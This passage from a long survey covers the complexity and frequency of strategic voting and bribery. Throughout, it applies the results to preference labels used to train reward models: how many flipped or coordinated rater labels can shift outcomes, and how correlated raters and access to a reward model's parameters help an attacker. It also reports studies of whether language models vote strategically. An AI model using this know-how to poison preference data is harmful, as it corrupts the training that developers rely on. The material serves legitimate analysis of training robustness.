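- after the 2: 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8

Half of 8 is 4, which is missing from the record, so no equal split exists. For weights 3, 2, 2 and 1, the record includes 4, so an equal split does exist. The record never has more than W + 1 entries, where W is the total weight, so the work grows roughly with the number of voters times W. A thousand voters with weights up to 100 need about 100 million steps at most, which a laptop can do in seconds. The problem becomes hard only when the weights have many digits, because each extra digit makes the input slightly longer but the record ten times longer.

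Zuckerman and colleagues show that when votes have equal weight, a coalition can manipulate veto by adding up the vetoes each rival needs to fall behind p and checking whether it has enough members to cast them. Lin's *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections* (2010) gives an example with 100 voters, of whom 40 veto x, 35 veto y and 25 veto z. A coalition of 22 likes x best and z least. If all 22 honestly veto z, y wins. For x to win, y needs six more vetoes and z needs 16, which takes all 22 members. Lin also proved that with equal weights, manipulation stays easy when each voter approves or vetoes any fixed number of candidates.

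Raters whose labels count equally are in this easy case. If a developer gave raters different weights, the formal hardness would return even for pair labels. Suppose each member of a weighted coalition labels all three pairs among p, b and c. Each will label p above both rivals, which leaves only the choice between b and c. If each rival has room for only half of the coalition's weight in extra wins, the members must divide their weights evenly between the two, which is PARTITION again. But if the developer rated reliability on a scale from 1 to 100, the weights would be small enough for the record of sums. A rater who supplies 500 labels also differs from a shareholder with 500 shares, because the rater can choose each label separately.

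When votes are weighted and each voter's preferences must stay consistent, even small changes can be hard to plan. Walsh (2008), in *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation*, studied an attacker who can alter some of a voter's pairwise preferences but not the whole ballot. In one case, candidates A and B meet first, and the winner meets C. The attacker wants C to win, but C would certainly lose to A, so B must beat A and then lose to C. The attacker can change how some voters compare A with B and B with C, but cannot change their preference for A over C.

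A consistent voter who ranks A above C cannot also rank both B above A and C above B. Each voter can therefore help in only one of the two contests, and the attacker must divide the voters' weights evenly between them. Walsh proved that finding such a division is NP-hard with three candidates, although the same rule is easy to manipulate when the coalition controls its whole ballots. He adds that the problem may become easy if preferences need not be consistent. It does become easy for pair labels, because the same rater can prefer A to C, B to A and C to B, which helps in both contests.

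### A short list of candidates

When votes have equal weight, fixing the number of candidates makes manipulation computationally easy under almost any voting rule, including single transferable vote and second-order Copeland. The argument requires that a computer can find the winner quickly and that the rule is anonymous, meaning that the result depends only on how many voters cast each ballot.

With m candidates there are m! possible rankings. Under an anonymous rule, a coalition of n members only has to decide how many of them submit each ranking, and the number of ways to do that is the binomial coefficient

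C(n + m! − 1, m! − 1).

For a fixed number of candidates m, the number of ballot combinations grows as a fixed power of the coalition size n. Three candidates allow six rankings, so a coalition of 100 has about 97 million combinations to try. If it mattered which member cast which ballot, there would be 6¹⁰⁰, a number with 78 digits. This argument doesn't apply to weighted votes, because swapping the ballots of a heavy voter and a light one can change the result.

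A polynomial-time calculation can still be impractical. With four candidates there are 24 rankings, and a coalition of 100 has about 5 × 10²⁴ combinations. Under the Borda count, every member can safely rank p first, so only the six orders of the three rivals remain and the number of combinations falls to 97 million. Betzler and colleagues also mention an exact method for the Borda count based on integer programming, a standard technique for optimising over whole numbers. The part of its running time that grows fastest depends only on the number of candidates.

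A prompt with four to nine responses, as in OpenAI's early work, is an election with few candidates. Nine responses can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so a lone rater could try every ranking under any voting rule that is quick to compute.

The argument is weaker once a reward model connects the prompts. A label on one pair can then change scores elsewhere, and the attacker may have to retrain the model to see the exact effect of each plan. Training it 97 million times would be impractical. This obstacle is unrelated to NP-hardness, and it disappears if the attacker can predict a label's effect without retraining.

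### Not knowing the other votes

All of these results assume that the attacker knows every other ballot. Less information can make the formal problem harder. Conitzer and Sandholm start from an election in which a weighted coalition faces an NP-hard problem and replace its members with ordinary voters whose ballots are completely random. The coalition's preferred candidate then has some chance of winning if and only if the original coalition could have made that candidate win. Deciding whether that chance is above zero is therefore NP-hard, even though nobody in the new election is manipulating.

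They then remove the weights by replacing each voter of weight k with k equal voters who are certain to vote alike. They conclude that manipulation can be NP-hard even with three candidates and a single manipulator who has an ordinary vote, when that voter is unsure how the others will vote.

There are two reasons to discount this result as protection for a pool of raters, even though raters rarely see one another's labels. The proof needs blocks of voters who always vote alike, which independent raters do not form. It also depends on the attacker having to distinguish a tiny chance of success from none. An attacker who can simulate the other votes could run 10,000 random elections for each plan and estimate its chance of success to within about one percentage point. That would not show whether a tiny chance is really zero, but it would be enough to choose between two plans whose chances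 differ by more than that margin.

A voter sometimes needs very little information to vote strategically. Conitzer and Walsh describe research on dominating ballots, false ballots that, given what the voter knows, never lead to a worse result than an honest one and sometimes lead to a better one. The seventh voter in the first Borda example has such a ballot even if they know only that neither c nor d is ahead of a. The ballot a, d, c, b gives three points to a, two to d and one to c, so neither c nor d can catch a. The winner must be a or b, and b receives nothing instead of the two points from an honest ballot. The lie never hurts the voter, and it changes the result in a's favour whenever b was one or two points ahead.

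Raters can be in the same position without seeing anyone else's labels. If a prompt has two good responses and one that is plainly broken, a rater can guess that the broken one will finish last. A rater who favors one of the good responses can then falsely label the broken one as better than the other good one, with little risk of making the broken one win.

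## How many votes it takes in a random electorate

A false label changes the winner only if the count is close. The hardness proofs do not show how often counts are close, so other researchers have used randomly drawn ballots to study how many votes an attacker would need. They found that a coalition's size usually determines whether it can succeed, so an attacker can often skip the hard calculation.

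### Two options and 10,000 labels

Suppose 10,000 raters each give one label on the same two responses, A and B, and each is equally likely to prefer either. The margin is the number of labels for A minus the number for B. Each label adds or subtracts one, so its variance is 1. The variances of independent labels add, so the margin has a variance of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 100.

An attacker wants A to win and can flip 50 labels from B to A. Each flip moves the margin by two, so 50 flips move it by 100. The flips reverse the result whenever B leads by less than 100, which happens in about 34 per cent of elections. A wins without help in half of elections, and B's lead is too large to overturn in the remaining 16 per cent.

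This attack is bribery rather than manipulation, because a rater who prefers A has no reason to lie about an isolated pair. But the same calculation for close counts also applies to coalitions.

If the raters prefer B by 55 per cent to 45, B's expected lead is 1,000 votes and the standard deviation is still about 100, so the attacker needs about 500 flips. Fifty flips would succeed in fewer than one election in 10¹⁸.

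| Labels | Standard deviation, even split | Flips that reverse an unwanted result in 34 per cent of elections | Flips needed against a 55/45 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 (0.5 per cent of labels) | about 500 (5 per cent) |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500 (0.05 per cent) | about 50,000 (5 per cent) |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 (0.005 per cent) | about 5,000,000 (5 per cent) |

If opinion is evenly split, the share of labels an attacker needs shrinks as the developer collects more, but it stays the same if there is a real majority.

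### The square-root threshold

*Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2007) proved a similar result for elections with any fixed number of candidates. Its theorems cover scoring rules such as plurality, veto and the Borda count, which award a fixed number of points for each place on the ballot. A coalition of k members adds its ballots to those of n honest voters.

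If k grows more slowly than the square root of n, the probability that the coalition can change the winner tends to zero. The proof has three steps:

1. The coalition can close a gap between two candidates by at most k times the points for a first place.
2. By the central limit theorem, the gap that the honest voters leave between two candidates varies over a range proportional to √n.
3. The chance that this gap is small enough for the coalition to close is therefore at most a constant times k/√n. With a fixed number of candidates, there are only so many pairs to check.

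In a Borda count with three candidates and 10,000 random rankings, the gap between any two candidates has a standard deviation of about 141 points. One extra ballot can narrow that gap by at most two points.

This part of the theorem requires the honest voters to vote independently and each of their ballots to be at least slightly unpredictable. Their ballots can follow different distributions.

For coalitions much larger than √n but still a vanishing share of the electorate, Procaccia and Rosenschein also assumed that all honest ballots come from one distribution. Under that assumption, if several candidates tie for the highest expected score, the coalition can almost always choose which of them wins. If a single candidate has the highest, the coalition almost never changes the winner. Some later summaries leave out the second case and report only that large coalitions succeed.

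When a large coalition can succeed, a simple strategy is enough. Every member ranks p first, and the members take turns ranking each rival last.

Procaccia and Rosenschein turned the theorems into a short algorithm. If the coalition's size k is well below √n, the algorithm fills in the coalition's ballots arbitrarily and checks whether p wins. If k is well above √n, it checks whether p has the highest expected score. In large electorates that meet the assumptions, the algorithm is almost never wrong. It does not cover the case where k is proportional to √n, which is where Procaccia and Rosenschein believed typically hard elections would be found, if they existed.

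Researchers disagree about what to call such results. In an earlier paper, *Junta Distributions and the Average-Case Complexity of Manipulating Elections* (2007), Procaccia and Rosenschein described their theory as one of average-case complexity. *On Approximating Optimal Weighted Lobbying, and Frequency of Correctness* argues that the theory instead measures how often an algorithm gives the right answer. Average-case complexity concerns the average running time of an algorithm that is always right, and a few extremely slow instances can make that average very large. The distinction matters less to an attacker, who may be content with a method that usually works.

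Xia and Conitzer (2008), in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, extended the threshold to nearly every common voting rule. Under a generalised scoring rule, each ballot produces a list of numbers, and the winner depends only on the order of their totals. Single transferable vote fits this definition if the list has an entry for each combination of a set of eliminated candidates and a candidate still standing, which makes 12 entries for three candidates. They proved that if the coalition grows no faster than n^p, where n is the number of voters and p is below one half, the chance that it can manipulate a random election is at most of order n^(p − 1/2). With p at one quarter, ten manipulators among 10,000 voters would have a chance of at most the order of one in ten.

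### Coalitions near the threshold

In the two-option example, the attacker's chances rise gradually with the number of flips. Ten flips reverse an unwanted result in about 8 per cent of elections, 25 in 19 per cent, 50 in 34 per cent and 100 in 48 per cent. The share cannot exceed 50 per cent because A already wins the other half of elections.

Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, proved that the same happens under every generalised scoring rule. They showed that, for coalitions of size c√n, the probability of success rises smoothly from zero towards one as c increases. They assumed that ballots are drawn independently from one distribution, which gives every possible ranking some minimum probability. They also assumed that every candidate has some minimum chance of winning, which excludes elections with a clear favourite.

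Mossel and colleagues suggested that manipulation may be tractable even at the threshold because the transition there is smooth. In problems such as satisfiability, the hardest instances tend to lie where the chance of a solution drops suddenly from near one to near zero. Smooth transitions are more typical of easy problems, but they do not prove that a problem is easy.

Their theorem is much too loose to predict how large a coalition an attacker would need. For three candidates and uniformly random rankings, their formula guarantees a coalition of about 386√n voters a 90 per cent chance of total control. That is more than the whole electorate unless n exceeds about 149,000.

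Experiments give more useful numbers. Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, simulated three-candidate veto elections with weighted votes, using 10,000 elections for each setting. The probability that a coalition of k could elect its favourite closely followed

1 − (2/3) × e^(−k/√n).

The curve starts at one third because the coalition's favourite wins that often without its votes. With 10,000 other voters, a coalition of 100 has a 75 per cent chance of electing its favourite, and a coalition of 300 has a 97 per cent chance.

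### The search for hard elections

Weighted veto elections are a good test because the manipulation problem a coalition faces can amount to PARTITION, a number-splitting problem. But a standard partitioning algorithm solved this problem with very little search in all of Walsh's random elections, including those near the threshold.

His explanation is that random votes rarely leave the coalition with exactly the weight it needs. If it has plenty to spare, almost any reasonable division of its vetoes works, and if it has too little, no division works. By a rough calculation, the share of hard elections falls in proportion to 1/(√k × 2^k). Trying every division takes about 2^k steps, so hard elections are rare enough to add little to the average running time.

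Walsh then built elections in which the manipulation problem was hard. Every honest voter vetoed the coalition's favourite, and the coalition had exactly twice the honest voters' total weight, so it had to divide its vetoes perfectly between the two rivals. The search took a lot of computation when the weights had about as many binary digits as the coalition had members. But adding a single voter who vetoed a candidate at random made the problem easy again, as long as that voter's weight was similar to a manipulator's. If the random veto goes against a rival, the coalition no longer needs a perfect split, and if it goes against the favourite, the coalition doesn't have enough weight to win.

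Single transferable vote is a tougher test because manipulating it is NP-hard even for one voter with an ordinary ballot. In *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote*, Walsh (2009) ran elections with up to 128 candidates and 128 other voters. With uniformly random ballots, the search grew roughly as 1.008ᵐ, where m is the number of candidates, compared with 1.62ᵐ in the worst-case bound. For 128 candidates, 1.008ᵐ is about 2.8 and 1.62ᵐ is more than 10²⁶.

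He also tried ballots that were not independent. In one model, each ballot drawn makes identical ballots more likely, so that the second voter has a 50 per cent chance of copying the first. The search grew even more slowly there. He then sampled two sets of real votes:

- ten teams of scientists ranking 32 possible trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft;
- ten votes on three candidates from a university hiring committee.

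These were easy too, although he had to duplicate voters and candidates to build the larger elections.

In *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* (2010), Walsh reported that almost all of the many millions of elections in his experiments were easy to manipulate or easy to prove safe. Often the calculation quickly showed that no insincere vote would work. Under the single transferable vote, a lone voter had a significant chance of changing the result only when there were few voters and few candidates. A large honest electorate therefore protected the result better than the difficulty of computing a manipulation did.

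### Bribery, control and mixed electorates

Xia (2012), in *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?*, extended the analysis to bribery and to control by adding or deleting votes. The number of candidates is again fixed, and the n ballots come independently from any one distribution. As n grows, the number of changes an attacker needs almost always falls into one of four categories:

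- none, because the attacker's candidate already wins;
- a number proportional to √n;
- a number proportional to n;
- no number is enough.

The first three cases all occur in the two-option example. A briber who wants A to win needs to flip no votes if A is ahead, some multiple of √n if opinion is evenly split and B is narrowly ahead, and a fixed share of n if B has a real majority. The fourth case occurs, for example, when an attacker can only delete ballots and wants an outright plurality win for a candidate nobody ranks first.

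The theorem doesn't identify which category an election belongs to. It also doesn't cover control by adding or removing candidates, the kind that matters when someone chooses which responses the raters compare.

That theorem assumes that all voters follow one distribution, but real groups are mixed. *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2023) relaxes this assumption with a semi-random model, in which an imaginary adversary picks each voter's distribution from a permitted set to make the election as vulnerable as possible. The voters then cast their ballots independently at random from those distributions, so the result is a worst case over distributions but not over individual ballots.

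For many common rules and a wide class of permitted distributions, the probability that a coalition of at most B out of n voters can gain by lying is on the order of B/√n, until it levels off. The same estimate holds for the probability that some group of B voters could change the winner by voting differently, whatever their preferences. Xia also proved an upper limit of this order for all generalised scoring rules, and his framework includes bribery and control by adding or deleting votes. In an electorate of 10,000, each extra attacker therefore adds about one percentage point to the probability, times a constant that the theorem does not specify.

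Making the last-placed candidate win is much harder than manipulation in general. Under most scoring rules, the probability that a coalition can gain by doing so is of the order of (B/√n)^(m − 1), where m is the number of candidates. With four candidates, 10,000 voters and a coalition of ten, this is 0.001, compared with 0.1 for any manipulation, again ignoring constants. An attacker who wants to promote the worst of several responses needs several close results at once.

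### How rare manipulable elections can be

Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, elections in which a voter gains by lying may still be too rare to matter. Quantitative versions of the theorem put a lower limit on how common such elections are when voters choose their rankings uniformly at random. The limit depends on ε, the share of elections whose results would have to change to turn the voting rule into one that nobody can manipulate or, in some versions, into a dictatorship.

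In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) considered a very simple attack, in which a random voter in a random election replaces their ballot with another random one. If the rule treats all candidates alike (is neutral), the voter gains with a probability of at least a constant times ε²/n. This result has no bearing on computational hardness, because with three candidates a voter has only six ballots to try.

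Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, dealt with four or more candidates. They proved that under a neutral rule with q candidates, the share of elections in which some voter can gain by lying is at least

ε² / (10⁴ × n³ × q³⁰).

With 1,000 voters and four candidates, the denominator is about 10³¹, so the guaranteed share is about 10⁻³¹ × ε². If an election had been held every second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10¹⁷ in total, all of them could be safe from manipulation without violating the bound.

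The same paper has another bound, ε² / (2n³q⁶(q!)²), which is stronger for short lists of candidates and gives about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ × ε² in this example. Because q! grows faster than any fixed power of q, the first bound is stronger for 20 or more candidates.

The first bound matters in theory because the guaranteed share shrinks only polynomially, as a fixed power of the numbers of voters and candidates. Isaksson and colleagues showed that a similar bound holds for a random voter who shuffles four neighbouring candidates on the ballot. A program that keeps drawing random elections and testing random lies will therefore find a successful one after a polynomial number of attempts on average. Complexity theory counts that as fast, so computational hardness cannot prevent every manipulation from being found. In practice, however, the search could take more than 10⁴¹ attempts for 1,000 voters and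 four candidates.

The true share can also be far higher than this lower bound. For the Borda count and other common rules, Xia's result puts it at the order of 1/√n, which is about 3 per cent for 1,000 voters if the unknown constant factor is ignored. The polynomial bound therefore can't be used to judge whether the practical risk is high or low.

Friedgut and colleagues gave three reasons why the result for four or more candidates does not make computational protection hopeless. Real votes are not uniformly random, the theorem covers only neutral rules, and perhaps only a few voters can find a successful lie.

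Mossel and Rácz (2012) removed the neutrality assumption in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*. A rule is not neutral if it excludes some results in advance, as a search engine does in child-safe mode. Their bound is even weaker, at ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ × n⁶⁷ × q¹⁶⁶), or about 10⁻³⁴⁰ × ε¹⁵ in the same example. They say that their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to optimise them.

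### What a lie is worth in votes

One can also measure a voting rule's weakness without assuming anything about how people vote. In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) ask how many extra copies of an honest ballot would serve a voter at least as well as the best lie. They call the largest number needed in any election the rule's manipulation leverage.

In one of their examples, with 13 voters and four candidates, the number of honest ballots needed to match a lie depends heavily on the voting rule. A voter ranks a, b, c, d, and under the Borda count d leads c by 27 points to 26. If the voter falsely puts c first and keeps the others in order, c gains two points and wins. Two extra honest ballots would also give c two points. Under single transferable vote, the same lie also makes c win, but the voter needs 12 copies of the honest ballot to be sure of doing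 as well however ties are broken.

For m candidates, the Borda count's leverage is m − 2. To see why this many copies are enough, suppose a lie makes x win, and let y be any candidate the voter likes less than x. An honest ballot puts x at least one point ahead of y, and no ballot can put x more than m − 1 points ahead. Switching from the honest ballot to the lie therefore improves x's margin over y by at most m − 2 points. Adding m − 2 honest copies improves it by at least as much, so, ties aside, y cannot win. The winner is then x or someone the voter likes better.

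Plurality's leverage is about half the number of voters. If a voter's favourite is far behind, a false vote can settle a close contest between the two leaders, while extra copies of the voter's honest ballot only add to the favourite's total. Single transferable vote has a leverage of n − 1. Berker and colleagues also proved that no rule that treats voters equally and lets every candidate win in some election can guarantee a leverage below m − 2 for electorates of every size. By this measure, the Borda count is the best such rule when voters greatly outnumber candidates.

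The argument for the Borda count uses only win totals, so it also covers raters who label every pair, even if their false labels are inconsistent. With four responses, lying adds at most as much influence as two extra honest raters would, and with nine, at most as much as seven would. With two responses it adds none, as expected for an isolated pair. The limit applies to which response gets the most wins, not to the size of its score.

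Recruiting like-minded raters is also a way around computational hardness. By this measure, someone who can recruit m − 2 of them gains at least as much as they would from the best possible lie, without calculating anything or knowing the other labels.

### Whether raters vote independently

How the square-root threshold applies to preference labels depends on whether we count the labels on one pair or in the whole dataset. If five raters compare each pair and opinion is evenly split, the unwanted response wins three to two 31 per cent of the time, and flipping one of the five labels reverses that result. For a general trait such as length, which affects comparisons across many prompts, the relevant number may be the size of the whole dataset.

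A large dataset can still contain few independent voters. Suppose 500 raters each label 20 pairs of a long and a short answer, and each rater always prefers the same length. There are 10,000 labels, but the margin's standard deviation is 20 × √500, or about 447, compared with 100 if the labels were independent. An attacker would need about 224 flips to reverse an unwanted result in 34 per cent of elections. Winning over about 11 of the 500 raters would have the same effect, because each controls 20 labels.

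The way a developer recruits raters can make the count closer than independent sampling would. Suppose a fixed panel has 4,500 raters who always prefer A, 4,500 who always prefer B and 1,000 who are equally likely to choose either. Only the undecided raters add variation, so the standard deviation of the margin falls to about 32. Moving the margin by one standard deviation now takes about 16 flips instead of 50. The raters still vote independently, but most of them are completely predictable, which violates the other condition in Procaccia and Rosenschein's first theorem.

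Xia's semi-random model allows for some dependence between voters. After the random draw, a second adversary sees all the ballots and may change a fixed share of them. However small that share is, the worst-case chance that one more voter can manipulate the election no longer tends to zero as the electorate grows. In the two-option example, changing 1 per cent of 10,000 labels can move the margin by 200, which is enough to produce a tie about 95 per cent of the time when each label is equally likely to go either way. Real raters are unlikely to depend on one another in this worst-case way, but the low probabilities in the theorems rely on independence.

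Raters also share instructions, which affect their labels, as the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in the Anthropic data showed. If an instruction's wording pushes many raters the same way, their labels are correlated.

Even a weak correlation has a large effect. If every two labels have a correlation of 0.01, the variance of the margin is

10,000 + 10,000 × 9,999 × 0.01,

or about 1,010,000, and the standard deviation is about 1,005. If the margin still follows a bell curve, 50 flips reverse an unwanted result in about 4 per cent of elections instead of 34, and the attacker needs about 500 to restore the original odds. With a constant correlation, the spread eventually grows in proportion to n instead of √n. The attacker then needs a fixed share of the labels however many the developer collects, although someone who controls the shared influence may not need to flip any.

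## Neural networks trained to cast strategic votes

Most hardness theorems assume that the attacker knows every other ballot. Real voters usually have less information, such as a poll, but might still learn strategies that help them on average. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) tested this by training more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically. Many succeeded, although their gains depended heavily on the voting rule.

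### The training task

Each network controlled one voter in an election with 3 to 6 candidates and 5 to 21 voters. Everyone else voted honestly. The network received its voter's utilities (numbers for how much the voter likes each candidate) and one kind of information about the electorate. It assigned a probability to every possible ranking of the candidates, and the most probable ranking became the ballot.

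Suppose two voters rank the candidates a > b > c, two rank them b > c > a, and one ranks them c > a > b. The six kinds of information would be as follows.

| Information | Input in this election |
|---|---|
| Plurality scores | a 2, b 2, c 1 |
| Plurality ranking | a and b level, c behind |
| Margin matrix | a beats b by 1, b beats c by 3, c beats a by 1 |
| Majority matrix | a beats b, b beats c, c beats a |
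| Qualitative margin matrix | the same wins, with b's over c marked as the largest |
| Honest winner (under the Borda count) | b |

Under the Borda count, honest ballots give b 6 points, a 5 and c 4. If one of the first two voters ranks a, c, b instead, all three candidates have 5 points and a fair lottery picks the winner. Whether this lie pays depends on how much the voter likes b. Holliday and colleagues measured a ballot's profitability as

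(expected utility with this ballot − expected utility with an honest ballot) / (utility of the favourite − utility of the least-liked candidate).

Suppose the voter values a at 1 and c at 0. If b is worth 0.2, the lottery is worth 0.4 on average and the lie has a profitability of 0.2. If b is worth 0.8, the lottery is worth 0.6 and the profitability is −0.2, compared with zero for a voter who is always honest.

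The benchmark was an ideal manipulator that knows every ballot and always casts one of the best ballots in reply. Six candidates allow only 720 rankings, so a computer can find the best reply by trying them all. These best replies also served as the correct answers in training. The networks came in 26 sizes, with one to three hidden layers, and the size needed to manipulate a voting rule gave a rough measure of how hard that rule was to manipulate.

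The elections came from three models of the electorate:

- In the uniform model, each voter's utility for each candidate is an independent random number between 0 and 1.
- In the spatial model, voters and candidates are random points on a plane, and voters prefer candidates who are closer to them.
- In the Mallows model, the voters' rankings scatter around a shared central ranking.

The experiment covered eight voting rules. Four were plurality, the Borda count, instant runoff and Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores. The other four rely on head-to-head majorities, and all of them elect the Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every rival head to head, if there is one. They differ when there is none:

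- Black's rule falls back on the Borda count.
- Minimax, also called maximin, elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest.
- Split Cycle looks for cycles, such as a beating b, b beating c and c beating a, and discards the narrowest win in each. Candidates with no remaining defeats win.
- Stable Voting narrows down the Split Cycle winners when there are several.

### Which rules the networks could exploit

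The Borda count was among the easiest rules to exploit. Smaller networks could learn to manipulate it than Stable Voting, and networks could do so from the majority matrix alone, which shows who wins each head-to-head contest but not by how much. The matrix is probably enough because a candidate who beats most rivals usually has a high Borda score too, so it shows which candidates are likely to be in contention. The voter can then rank the contender they prefer first and the other last. Networks that received the margins, which determine the Borda scores exactly, did better still against the Borda count and Black's rule, but the margins added little against the other rules.

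This result matters for preference training because pooling labels often amounts to a Borda count. A rater who can guess which of any two responses most people prefer can approximate the majority matrix without seeing anyone else's labels.

First-place totals were much less useful. With six candidates, they helped the networks manipulate plurality and perhaps slightly helped with the Borda count, but they didn't help with the other rules.

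Instant runoff gave the ideal manipulator more profit than some of the other rules, but the networks captured little of it. They did best when told who would win if everyone voted honestly, earning 30 to 40 per cent of the ideal manipulator's profit. Instant runoff is therefore harder, but not impossible, to exploit with partial information.

Minimax and Split Cycle were the most resistant rules overall. Under the uniform and Mallows models, the networks gained only slightly more from manipulating them than from manipulating instant runoff. Under the spatial model, even the best networks gained nothing by manipulating Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's rule. Condorcet winners are common in that model, which may explain part of this result, but not why Stable Voting, which also elects them, was less resistant.

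The networks learned to exploit Nanson's rule under the uniform and Mallows models, although computing a strategic ballot for it is NP-hard. The hardness theorem applies only when there are many candidates, so the two results are consistent.

Small details of an election also affected manipulability. Stable Voting was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more manipulable with 10, because an even number of voters can leave two candidates exactly tied head to head, which gives a single ballot more power. With three candidates and an even number of voters, the manipulability of instant runoff depended on how it handled ties for last place.

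Some of the resistance may come from the training method. Against Minimax and Split Cycle, some networks had negative average profitability, so they would have done better by always voting honestly. They had been trained to pick the ballot most likely to be optimal, which is not always the one with the highest average profit. Suppose a lie gains 0.1 in six elections out of ten and loses 0.3 in the other four. It usually beats an honest ballot, but it loses 0.06 on average. Holliday and colleagues also tried counting every profitable ballot as correct and got similar results, but that method also ignores the size of the losses. A learner trained directly on profit might therefore do better against these rules.

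### Computing, information and opportunity

A voter may fail to manipulate an election because the calculation is too hard, because information is missing or because no lie would work. The amount the ideal manipulator gains shows how much lying can achieve. NP-hardness barely matters in this experiment because there are so few candidates, so the gap between a network and the ideal manipulator reflects both missing information and imperfect learning.

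Separating these two causes requires knowing the highest average profit that each kind of information allows, which Holliday and colleagues did not calculate. They note that a voter who knows the plurality ranking could estimate the best ballot by drawing random elections and keeping those that match the ranking. Elections that match a given margin matrix may be too rare for this method to work.

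As the number of candidates rose from three to six, the ideal manipulator gained more by lying, but the networks captured a smaller share of that gain.

*How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?* (Dellis and Kröger, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment with people that removed the information problem. Participants saw all the other voters' ballots, which were cast by a computer, and then voted on three or four candidates. They cast fewer optimal ballots under instant runoff than under the Borda count, and experience improved their voting only under the Borda count. They would have earned more under instant runoff if they had submitted the ballots they cast under the Borda count.

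Many participants still voted dishonestly despite the complexity. They often swapped their two favourite candidates, and did so more under instant runoff. With so few candidates, software would have found the best ballot immediately. The complexity of instant runoff can therefore protect an election from manipulation by unaided people, but not by anyone using a computer.

### Coalitions and larger electorates

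A lone voter almost never changes the result of a large election, so an attacker would need a coalition. Holliday and colleagues leave coalitions for later work.

Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, studied large electorates without training any networks. An election counts as manipulable if any group of voters, however large, could get a result that all of them prefer by changing their ballots together. In Durand's model, a fixed share of the voters hold the same ranking and the rest choose rankings at random. As the electorate grows, almost every election is manipulable if that share is below a threshold, and almost none is if the share is above it. His formulas give these thresholds:

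| Rule | 4 candidates | 9 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Minimax | 14 per cent | 14 per cent |
| Nanson's rule | 18 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Borda count | 40 per cent | 70 per cent |

OpenAI described the same range in 2022, with four to nine responses per prompt. In this model, if a large pool of raters ranked nine responses and a developer combined the rankings by Borda count, a coalition could almost always find a successful lie unless about 70 per cent of the raters agreed on the whole ranking, which is a lot to expect. However, the coalition knows every ballot and can recruit everyone who would benefit, which is far more than a few dishonest raters could manage.

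Durand found a similar order among the rules in elections built from Netflix ratings, with at least 1,000 voters each. Instant runoff was manipulable in less than 12 per cent of these elections for every number of candidates from 3 to 11. Minimax did better than Nanson's rule once there were more than three candidates, and the Borda count did much worse than either. Instant runoff looks safer here than in the neural network experiment, where the ideal manipulator profited from manipulating it, but the two studies measure different kinds of manipulation. A lone voter in a small committee can exploit a near-tie, but a coalition in a large electorate often has to overturn a clear lead.

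In *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, Li, Shah and Giusti (2026) trained a network to choose ballots for about a fifth of the voters. Each ballot served only that voter's own utility, not the shared aim of a coalition. The voting rule was also a neural network, so the strategic network could calculate how a small change to a ballot would affect each candidate's chances and adjust the ballot accordingly.

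The strategic voters gained even when they knew only their own utilities, and the electorate as a whole became worse off. Li and colleagues then trained the voting rule and the strategic voters against each other. This made the rule more robust when the strategic voters knew either only their own utilities or everyone's, but not consistently when they knew who would win an honest election. A reward model is also a neural network, so an attacker with access to its parameters could in principle use the same kind of calculation.

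Holliday and colleagues' method cannot handle long lists of candidates because the network needs a separate output for every possible ranking, and seven candidates would require 5,040 outputs. The researchers plan to switch to reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trying ballots and receiving feedback on the results.

Another limit is that all of their networks submitted full rankings, not the separate pair labels that most raters give.

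### Language models as voters

A language model can read a description of an election and choose a ballot without any special training. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a model would find a lie that benefits its voter. The test has 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five candidates, and the model's voter can gain by lying in exactly half of them. The prompt includes the other four ballots. A program tries every possible ballot, at most 120 per election, to work out which lies succeed.

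The paper does not report results for any language model. It gives three reference success rates for elections in which a voter can gain by lying: 0 per cent for honest voting, 22 per cent for a random valid ballot, and 100 per cent for exhaustive search. The random-ballot rate is 30 per cent under instant runoff and 13 per cent under the Borda count, so a model's raw success rates under the two rules would not be directly comparable. The test also limits each answer to 256 tokens, or fragments of words, which leaves little room for written reasoning. A low score would therefore not rule out manipulation by a model that can run code, since a short program can check 120 ballots.

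In *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026), small language models playing voters moved towards the leading candidates after seeing a poll, but the prompt for the single-winner elections included a discussion of wasted votes and the name of the likely winner.

The closest evidence on whether language models misreport preferences comes from matching markets, which pair applicants with places. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had models represent five applicants and five employers, schools or nurseries, and told every model everyone's preferences. Under two of the matching procedures, the models reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people had in comparable experiments.

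An applicant can gain from a false report under one of those two procedures, which reruns the matching after removing claims that blocked other applicants without helping the person who made them. Hoshino and colleagues also found that a strategyproof procedure did not always produce more truthful reports than this one, so the models' honesty did not depend only on whether lying could help.

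## One dishonest rater in preference training

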